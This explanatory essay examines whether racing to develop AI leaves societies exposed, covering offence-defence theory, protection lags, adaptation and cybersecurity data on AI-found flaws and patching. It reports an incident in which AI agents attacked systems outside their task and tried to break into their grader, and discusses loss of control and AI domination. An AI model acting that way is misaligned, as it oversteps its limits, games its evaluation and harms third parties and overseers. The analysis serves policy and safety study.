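# Whether racing to accelerate AI development leaves societies defensively exposed

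## The claim and its main terms

Companies and governments are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers disagree about how this affects everyone's safety. Some argue that when AI capability advances quickly and spending on defence, resilience and coordination does not keep up, societies become easier to harm and power shifts towards one dominant actor. Others argue that faster progress is safer because it brings protection sooner or keeps a better actor in the lead. The disagreement began before today's AI systems, with arguments about nanotechnology and engineered disease. It became front-page news in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI laboratories said that development should slow down.

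Protein design illustrates the dispute on a small scale. Programs such as RFdiffusion have made designing new proteins much cheaper and faster, and the online magazine Big Think notes that the same tools can speed up work on both vaccines and pathogens. A small laboratory can now afford to look for a cure, and a lone person can afford to look for a weapon. Big Think judges that the cures from technologies of this kind have so far outpaced the harms. The two sides disagree about whether that would remain true if development became much faster.

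### The terms

In this debate, racing means developing AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a competitor or catch up with one. A company without rivals could move fast without racing. This distinction matters because the argument is partly about speed and partly about competition.

The competitors are building frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The term is relative, so last year's frontier model may be fairly ordinary now. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. If that gap holds, a great many people will be able to do next year whatever a frontier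 model can do today, without anyone's permission. Superintelligence, which is further off, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task.

Most capabilities of frontier models are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both attack and defence. A program that finds flaws in software helps the owner to repair them and an intruder to exploit them. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) shows through several examples that it is hard to sort technologies into defensive and offensive ones. Many analysts thought that the missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States, though it looks purely defensive, would make an American first strike more likely, since the country would have less to fear from retaliation.

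Defensive exposure is the harm that an attacker or a failing AI system could do now, given the protection already in place. A software patch that nobody has installed does not reduce exposure, nor does a vaccine that exists only as a design. Exposure also differs from past damage, because a society can be badly exposed for years and escape harm by luck.

Resilience is a society's capacity to avoid, withstand and recover from harm, and to adapt to new sources of it. Bengio and colleagues divide it into four functions. In the case of a cyberattack, a society can resist the attack with stronger log-in checks, absorb it by cutting off infected machines while backup systems keep essential services running, recover using clean copies stored offline, and adapt before the next one by making incident reporting compulsory so that everyone can learn from it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024)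 focuses almost entirely on adaptation. It defines resilience as the capacity to repeatedly identify risks, work out possible responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. A country could be well defended against last year's attacks and still be slow at this cycle, and for an argument about speed, that slowness is the bigger worry. Bengio and colleagues add that there is little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harm.

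### Exposed to what

The word "exposed" covers three threats, and a measure that helps against one may do nothing about another.

The most familiar threat is misuse by people. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in a set of real software. They could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from such tools.

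A separate threat, which requires no human attacker, comes from AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. Seven months later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) an incident involving the AI company OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more skilled swarm with the same inclinations could take over the entire internet. This is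 one executive's forecast. The incident is firmer evidence, but of bad behaviour rather than of the capacity to do great damage.

Another threat is domination by whoever controls the best AI. A dominant actor is a state, company or AI system so far ahead that no coalition of others could check it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, described this fear in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch the population, administer and fight for them, and those people can refuse. If AI does the watching and robots do the fighting, a very small group could control a country without relying on people who might refuse. This kind of domination does not require a break-in or a malfunction, so better software repairs and vaccines would do little to prevent it. If the dominant actor is itself an AI system, domination and loss of control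 are the same event.

### The argument in four premises

The case against racing rests on four premises:

1. AI strengthens attackers as well as defenders.
2. Protection reaches those who need it later than the capability to attack.
3. Competitors in a race spend too little on protection.
4. Speed widens leads, so that one actor may come to dominate and others can no longer check it.

Premise 1 is only that attackers gain, not that they gain more than defenders. Anyone who accepts that AI is dual-use has more or less accepted this premise already.

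Premise 2 is about the protection lag, the time between a harmful capability becoming available and protection reaching those who need it. In *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a lag between dangerous nanotechnology and adequate defences against it as a "period of vulnerability".

Premise 3 rests on economic reasoning. Bengio and colleagues note that resilience benefits nearly everyone a little, so each company or agency has only a weak reason to pay for it, and that AI developers bear only part of the losses if their products do harm. Competition weakens these incentives further. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

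Premise 4 depends on the shape of growth as well as its speed. Buterin explained why in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. If one developer's AI is twice as powerful as another's and both double every year, the ratio stays at two to one. But if greater power also makes a system improve at a faster rate, the ratio rises. In the worst case, a single discovery brings a sudden leap, and whoever makes that discovery first finds all the other improvements before anyone else can.

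These premises support several conclusions, and most of the conclusions do not need all of them.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that faster progress leaves societies more exposed to misuse, provided that the lag before protection arrives shrinks by a smaller factor than progress speeds up. Suppose new harmful capabilities appear at a steady rate of *r* a year and each goes unanswered for *L* years. On average, *r* × *L* of them are then unanswered at any moment. With four new capabilities a year and a lag of six months, two are unanswered at a time. If progress doubles in speed and the lag stays the same, four are unanswered. If the lag also falls to three months, the number returns to two, and if it falls further, society ends up safer than it was. This calculation treats all capabilities as equally dangerous, which they are not, but it identifies the disagreement between accelerationists, who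 expect *L* to fall fast, and their critics, who do not.

The argument also needs premise 3 to conclude that racing in particular is to blame and that the competitors will not correct the problem themselves. Without premise 3, companies might close the gap unprompted, because customers want protection from theft. The argument also relies heavily on premise 3 when the threat is an AI system acting against its developers' wishes. Premise 1 does not apply in that case, since there is no attacker to strengthen. The argument then rests on the claims that methods of control arrive later than the capabilities they are meant to control, and that developers in a hurry underspend on them.

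Domination needs only premise 4. It could come about in a world with excellent cybersecurity and no terrorists.

The full claim, that racing makes societies both easier to harm and easier to dominate, requires all four premises. Even if all four are true, it does not follow that anyone should slow down, because that depends on what rivals would do in the meantime and what protection and other benefits societies would lose by waiting, neither of which the premises cover.

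Reducing the risk of misuse can also increase the risk of domination, and vice versa. The worry about misuse is that dangerous abilities will spread to too many people, and the worry about domination is that a few people will control them. Both can be right, about different capabilities or different years. Restricting the best models to a few licensed companies, for example, keeps them from criminals but makes a monopoly more likely. Buterin ran nine small online polls on a related choice, asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single group with a ten-year head start. Delay won every poll, though the proposed monopolist varied.

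### How the debate developed

Bostrom's 2002 paper introduced the debate's first technical term, differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that protection comes first. Some bans work well enough even if a few people break them, but with self-replicating nanobots a single breach could end humanity. Bostrom thought people could instead influence how quickly technologies arrive and in what order. He also gave an early form of the opposing view in the same paper, arguing for getting superintelligence early because it would hasten defences against nanotechnology and so shorten the period of vulnerability. Nielsen, rereading the passage in 2024, objected that this works only if superintelligence helps defence more than offence, and suspected that few people would still count building it as a protective measure.

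The accelerationist movement came two decades later. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in a post quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argued that markets and competition adapt to a new technology better than any central authority can, so society should let them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought a similar message to a much larger audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He defined accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", wrote that any deceleration of AI would lead to deaths, and listed Beff Jezos first among the movement's patron saints.

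Buterin's *My techno-optimism* replied to Andreessen's manifesto six weeks after it appeared. It shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology in general but made an exception for AI, which Buterin thought might be more like the arrival of a new species than the printing press. The essay proposed d/acc, a programme to accelerate defensive and decentralising technologies in particular. Both people who wanted to speed up AI and people who feared AI praised the essay.

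Calls for a pause in AI development also date from 2023. Amodei thought they made little sense then, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down, citing the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. He published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed it within about an hour, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and, by evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was a bid to write their own regulations. The executives agreed more on direction than on detail. *AI rivals found rare agreement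 on safety* (ABC News, 2026) lists obstacles to their agreement, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump.

The main camps, as they stood after that, overlap a good deal:

- Accelerationists, e/acc among them, want technology in general to advance as fast as it can.
- Sacks and others who put the contest with China first hold that slowing down would let adversaries catch up.
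- Supporters of d/acc care more about which technologies advance than about the overall speed.
- Advocates of pacing, such as Amodei, want to limit how fast frontier capabilities improve without stopping development.
- Supporters of a ban, among them the US senator Bernie Sanders, want a pause and a law against the most advanced AI.
- Advocates of resilience start from the expectation, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states outright, that frontier AI will cause some incidents whatever safeguards it has, and want societies to prepare for them.

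## Which side a technology favours, and how long protection takes to arrive

People who disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders are often talking about different things. Some mean the offence–defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Others mean the protection lag, which is how long protection takes to arrive. Suppose a bank can offset every $10 that thieves spend on drills by spending $1 on a better vault. The balance heavily favours the bank, but if the vault takes three years to build, thieves can still rob the bank in the meantime. An accelerationist who expects defenders to win in the end and a critic who expects years of damage first could both be right about the same field.

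### The offence–defence balance

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war, where it described how easily one army could capture another's territory. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when attacking is easy compared with defending, states feel more threatened by one another and become more willing to attack first. Sean Lynn-Jones expressed the balance as a ratio of costs in 1995. If a state must invest $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has invested $1 million in its defence, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* also defined it as a ratio of costs, in response to critics who complained that the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured.

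Complaints about the concept continued in Blagden's *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021), which questions whether a meaningful balance exists. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several things people use the term for, including the temptation to attack, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of the work. It concludes that asking which side is ahead is probably less useful than pushing the balance towards defence. That is sensible advice for a minister with a security budget, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether AI should develop faster, who needs to know whether speed favours attack or defence.

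Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, defined the term more exactly. Their function, *F*(*A*, *D*), gives the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. The balance is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that achieves a chosen level of success, such as one day's blackout, so a higher number means an easier attack. Each balance is specific to an objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so there is no single balance for AI, or even for cyberattacks.

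The 3:1 ratio also assumes that if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, then $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is often false. If a country can afford to wall off only half its border, it gets little protection because attackers can go around the wall. Doubling the budget closes the gap and provides far more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in large part because of the cost, and they find it plausible that the defence would have done notably better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources.

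### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled ground invasions and attacks on software, and found in both cases that growing investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. When both sides have few resources, each covers only scattered points, and extra effort lets the attacker exploit more of the places the defender has missed. Eventually the defender has enough resources to leave no gaps.

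Three conditions are together enough to produce this late turn towards defence: a fully defended point withstands attack, a rich enough defender can fully defend every point, and an attacker who fails at every point achieves nothing overall. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way long before there were enough of them to block every missile. If both sides keep adding missiles in equal numbers, more missiles hit the target.

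Software is the most important case for AI, because automated tools can multiply both sides' efforts cheaply. The software model makes the simplifying assumptions that the two sides' discoveries overlap only by chance, no new flaws appear, discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left, and the contest has a single round. It also treats a flaw as closed once the defender has found it.

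An invented example shows how much that last simplification matters. A program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker finds 100*p* flaws on average. The defender misses a share 1 − *p* of those, so if it immediately patches every flaw it finds, 100*p*(1 − *p*) remain open to attack. If half of the flaws it finds are still unpatched, the number rises to 100*p*(1 − *p*/2).

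| Chance of finding a given flaw (*p*) | Open flaws if the defender patches every find at once | Open flaws if half of the defender's finds are unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 0.99 | about 1 | about 50 |

Better tools help defenders only if people install enough of the fixes, which in this example means more than half. With prompt patching, better tools first hurt the defender and then nearly end the problem. If a quarter of the flaws found stay unpatched, the number of open flaws peaks at 33 and falls to 25 once the tools are perfect. If half or more stay unpatched, the number never falls, and every improvement that both sides share makes the program easier to attack.

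Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender. In the extreme case where both sides find exactly the same flaws, a defender who patches them all at once leaves the attacker none to exploit. But if half of those flaws stay unpatched, 25 are open at *p* = 0.5 and nearly 50 at *p* = 0.99. Overlap helps the defender while tools are mediocre, but it hardly makes up for missing patches once tools are good.

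Most defenders may not patch quickly. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that reasoning about how the offence-defence balance scales relies on defenders investing more as the danger grows. Many firms do not, and only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been a reasonable risk because skilled attackers were too scarce to target most firms. AI makes each extra attack cheaper, so the same neglect becomes riskier.

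Assuming that no new flaws appear is also unsafe. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models software that gains flaws with every release and staff who can repair only a limited number at a time. In the model, a backlog grows whenever usable findings arrive faster than repairs. Overloaded staff also get worse at sorting the findings, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. Faghani tested this only in a simulation with invented data, which illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its size. Garfinkel and Dafoe had partly allowed for the problem, writing that defenders would have a decisive long-run advantage if they could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. The model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) also accounts for repair, and its expected total number of successful exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than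 both the discovery and the patching of flaws.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) raises a different doubt, about the defensive tools themselves. In its model, an attacker's AI strengthens attacks and also makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect grows as the defender invests more in AI. Heavy investment eventually protects the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but in this one it also gives the attacker more to undermine.

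### The protection lag

A defender can be certain of blocking every particular attack eventually and still never be fully protected, because new attacks keep appearing. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove this for AI systems whose range of possible attacks keeps growing. A long-run advantage for defenders is therefore a poor guide to the danger in a given year, which depends on how long each protection takes to arrive.

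*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long cyberattack and defence take by breaking each into steps. An attacker has to find a software flaw and turn it into a working exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues had a panel of AI personas use test results to estimate how likely each step is to succeed in a given week with a particular AI model's help. They set installation time at about nine weeks, using industry data on how long firms take to fix known flaws.

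Their estimates imply that with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the attacker takes about 39 weeks on average to develop a working exploit for a single flaw, and the defender takes about 35 to release a patch. With Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, the attacker takes about 7 weeks and the defender about 10. Installing the patch takes another 9 weeks in both cases, so the defender's total falls from 44 weeks to 19. The attacker's time falls by more than four-fifths, and the defender's by a little over half.

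The exact numbers of weeks deserve little weight because they come from AI-generated guesses. A more reliable finding is that AI speeds up the writing and testing of patches but, in this model, does not get people to install them. In the full model, where an attacker and a defender compete over several flaws, giving both the newest AI raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's losses. The defender gained substantially only when it had better AI than the attacker.

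In the earlier calculation of unanswered capabilities as *r* × *L*, accelerationists count on the lag, *L*, to fall fast. The time needed for research and engineering may well fall fast, but there is no obvious reason to expect the same of installation, training and procurement.

*L* can also be long without leading to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between consequential capability changes with the time needed to assess each one and respond adequately. If responses take longer than the interval (*r* × *L* > 1), more than one change is unanswered at any moment, on average. But existing restrictions may cover the new behaviour, or the developer may delay deployment until controls are ready. A lag also does not mean that the gap between capability and control is widening, since that depends on the size of each change as well as its timing.

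How long protection takes to arrive also depends on when one starts counting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its widespread use and the later transformation of society. The gaps between these stages were often long for earlier general-purpose technologies, but governments should not count on that with AI. Labour and education policy can respond to economic changes as they come, but security policy has to start from the first stage because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have it.

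### Adapting before a capability spreads

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi and four co-authors, describes a chain of events that leads to harm: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and then wider damage. If protection takes years, they are spent on adaptation, which takes the first two steps as given and tries to prevent or limit the other three.

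Criminals might use AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal secrets and sell them to a foreign state. The company can avoid the attempt by making its employees' contact details hard to find, and governments can discourage it with a credible threat of punishment. If the emails arrive anyway, the company can defend itself by training staff to recognise them and by giving very few people access to the most sensitive files. If the criminals get in, the company can still remedy some of the harm if it has planted false documents among the real ones, which make the stolen material less useful to the buyer.

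Bernardi and his co-authors apply the same scheme to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. A country could limit automation in high-stakes decisions, require human approval, and remove AI systems that make bad decisions. The scheme fits this case less well, because people can remove a harmful system only if they still have the power to do so.

The protection lag is the time a society takes to complete the three-step cycle of spotting a risk, choosing a response and carrying it out, minus any warning time it had before the capability became available. With smoking, most of the delay came in the third step, since societies took decades to act after the harm was widely understood. According to Bernardi et al., known remedies can go unused because the people who must act don't share an understanding of the problem, institutions lack money or skill, or countries fail to coordinate.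 AI could greatly speed up the first two steps, but it is harder to see how it would speed up the third when a parliament has to act.

Road safety is a more encouraging precedent. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, deaths rose with the number of vehicles until around 1970, then began to fall even as the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped. Adaptation reduced deaths, but only after motor vehicles had been killing people for most of a century.

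*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension between coping, which means preserving a system as it was, and adapting, which can mean changing it. A hospital that restores its old computers the day after an attack has coped well but is still vulnerable to the same attack.

How much time a society has depends on how fast the capability spreads. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, starts from this kind of fall in cost. It distinguishes policies that target the frontier as it moves from policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Governments can watch the huge computing clusters that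 frontier models need. But a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, and it often takes only a couple of years to go from needing a world-class cluster to running on a gaming chip in a laptop. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner therefore proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. If protection takes three years to put in place from the first clear warning, and the capability becomes widespread after one year, society is exposed for two years. If the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, as Bengio and colleagues found, the buffer will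 be long enough only for quick measures unless the warning comes well before the frontier model does.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen this buffer. Developers can delay the open release of new capabilities, or researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also favours resilience over strict limits on who can have the technology, because such limits depend on a single chokepoint. Toner admits that a buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models already available to everyone much better at hacking, and if AI advances very quickly, several threats may arrive together. Her argument also excludes AI takeover, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than they are.

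A common reply is that defenders can use each new frontier model against attackers who have only the previous one. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a counterexample: even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that an attacker designed with a weaker one. The defender's lead matters less when the defender's task is much harder than the attacker's.

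### Hard cases

The American missile shield, which many analysts thought would encourage a first strike, seems to break the distinction between attack and defence. A shield can protect a country much better if that country attacks first, as a standard formula that Garfinkel and Dafoe use for missile defence shows. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 interceptors, each with an even chance of destroying the missile it targets. If an enemy launches 100 missiles, 50 get through on average. If the country strikes first and destroys 80 of those missiles on the ground, it can aim five interceptors at each of the remaining 20, and on average fewer than one gets through.

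The exact definition accounts for this because it defines the balance relative to an objective. The same shield makes it harder to hit a city and easier to win a war by starting it. Calling a technology defensive is therefore not enough to show that more of it is safer. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* gives another reason for caution. It models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. A strong offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars are quicker and cheaper. A partial shift towards defence, from a strong offensive advantage to a moderate one, could therefore leave both states worse off. This result is about rival states and is not a reason to withhold software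 patches from hospitals.

Strength in one field can sometimes make up for weakness in another. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite an argument that easy cyberattacks may help defenders on land, for instance by letting a country sabotage an invader's computers. For biological threats, Toner suggests measures such as screening access to key materials and stockpiling protective equipment, neither of which requires AI to design cures faster than weapons.

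However, such substitutes may be weaker than they look. Faghani compared faster repair with segmentation, which means dividing a network so that an intruder cannot easily spread. In a network built around a few hubs, doubling repair capacity brought the risk score to 0.66, while segmentation alone left it at 0.83 and the two together brought it to 0.62. These figures contradict his claim in the summary that segmentation can do more than faster repair in such networks.

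AI is the hardest technology to classify as favouring attackers or defenders. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI is mostly neutral until someone develops and deploys it in a particular setting, and that the same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. The balance depends partly on who can access the system, how easily users can modify it and what safeguards surround it. Small clinics and criminals can both get a freely available model, but communities with little technical knowledge may be unable to use it to protect themselves, and criminals can still target them.

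Corsi and colleagues also think that offensive uses of a neutral technology are often easier to develop than defensive ones, because an attacker can exploit one existing weakness while a defender has to coordinate many people and keep adapting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI to counter AI-enabled threats may also speed up offensive capabilities, and that the effect on the balance between offence and defence is sometimes unpredictable.

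## Cybersecurity: finding flaws faster than they can be fixed

Cybersecurity is the field with the most evidence on whether AI strengthens attackers and whether protection arrives late. Software flaws get public ID numbers and publication dates, and several companies track which flaws attackers later use.

Attackers clearly gain something from AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker with a zero-day exploit, a tool that uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Google believes AI helped develop the exploit, the first such case it has identified. The attacker planned to use it on a large scale, but Google discovered it first and may have prevented the attack.

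Whether protection arrives late is harder to establish, because a flaw passes through several people's hands before anyone is safer.

### From discovery to installation

Someone finds a flaw, checks that it is real and reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write and release a patch. After an agreed time the finder publishes the details, and everyone who runs the software has to install the patch.

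AI has sped up finding software flaws more than fixing them. Each publicly recorded flaw gets a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. A separate tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to searches with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes: the organisations that issue CVE numbers have been clearing backlogs, and many open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, are getting sustained scrutiny for the first time.

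Finding a flaw that already exists makes people safer if it is fixed before attackers exploit it, so a higher count of discovered flaws is not in itself bad news.

The next step, checking the candidate flaws, still takes a lot of human time. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. By 2 November the programme had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. External reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). About five in six candidates were still waiting for external review.

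In October Anthropic began to skip the review for projects that agree to it. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that sends unreviewed reports straight to maintainers, who must check them themselves. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received this way, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to judge the other nine. One project is a small sample, but it suggests that the 94% rate may not carry over to unreviewed reports.

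AI can also help write patches, and a company with thousands of engineers is well placed to use it for this. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credits language models for the volume.

Open-source projects appear to be much slower. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models listed 217 as fixed on 2 November, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The programme had added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws and 15 fixes since 8 September. VulnCheck called the record "a staggering failure". How bad it looks depends on which total the fixes are compared with and which count of fixes is used. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000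 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a later count from Anthropic of 629 confirmed patches.

| Fixes | Counted against | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 | 37,966 candidates, most of them unreviewed | 0.6% |
| 217 | 7,349 entries in the public ledger | 3.0% |
| 217 | 5,083 flaws either fixed or reported to maintainers | 4.3% |
| 629 | 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects | 12.4% |

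Candidate flaws are a poor denominator for the repair rate, since maintainers cannot repair a flaw that nobody has told them about. The ledger also covers only open-source software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without reporting it there. Even so, on the most favourable of these counts, seven out of eight flaws were still open.

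Leaving flaws unpatched is getting riskier. Duplicates in the ledger, meaning flaws that someone else had also found, rose from 2 to 1,670 in the same eight weeks. Such overlap helps defenders only if they patch promptly. Until they do, it makes an attacker more likely to find the same flaw.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time maintainers have before the company discloses a flaw. From January 2027, they will have 30 days instead of 90 for serious flaws, and 45 days for others. Anthropic argues that the old window assumed that fixes happened at human speed and that anyone else was unlikely to find the same flaw, and that neither assumption still holds. But maintainers were struggling with the old deadline. In November, some serious flaws that Anthropic had reported more than 90 days earlier were still undisclosed, and the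 company gave their maintainers another 30 days. Anthropic also accepts that some repairs cannot meet the new deadlines, such as those to critical infrastructure or those that require changing a shared technical standard.

A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers to release patches, but it doesn't make users install them. Under the new policy, Anthropic will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch is available. In the industry data that Landolt and colleagues used, installation took about nine weeks. At that pace, the details would come out about a month before a typical firm had finished installing the patch.

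Installing patches is the step that AI has helped least. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws detected on their systems that also appear on a US government list of flaws attackers already use. These are the flaws owners have most reason to fix quickly. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports that Verizon also found repairs taking longer than before. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, better tools on both sides eventually helped the defender only if more than half of the flaws it found were patched. If new flaws arrive twice as fast, repair times have to halve just to keep the number of open flaws level.

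Organisations cannot safely install every patch immediately, because a hurried patch can break the system it was meant to protect. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, but the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. One agency's outage does not establish how common this is, but it does mean that testing a patch before installing it may be sensible, even though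 every day of testing adds to the protection lag.

### How many of the flaws attackers use

The evidence so far suggests that flaws are accumulating faster than people can deal with them. The most reassuring counterevidence is VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has held steady while the number of recorded flaws doubled.

In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery. That rate, 1.3%, was about the same as the rate for all flaws, so AI-found flaws do not appear to have been unusually useful to attackers. This weakens the case for alarm about a "vulnpocalypse", a predicted wave of newly discovered flaws that criminals would exploit en masse. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity as concluding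 that frontier models had so far been more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. By November, attackers had used 2 of the 442 recorded flaws that VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic.

If attackers exploited exactly 1.4% of the flaws recorded in each year, they exploited about 670 of those from 2025 and about 1,400 of those from 2026 up to mid-November. A constant share would therefore mean that attackers kept up with the growing number of flaws. If they had been able to handle only a fixed number, the share would have halved.

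Direct counts also point to a rise, though a smaller one. Google counted an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. Zero-days rose only from 8 a month to 11. Most of the increase therefore came from flaws that attackers used after a patch was public, which rose from about 2.5 a month to about 7. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the company's researchers as suggesting that attackers may find it easier to use AI to learn from published patches and announcements than to discover flaws themselves.

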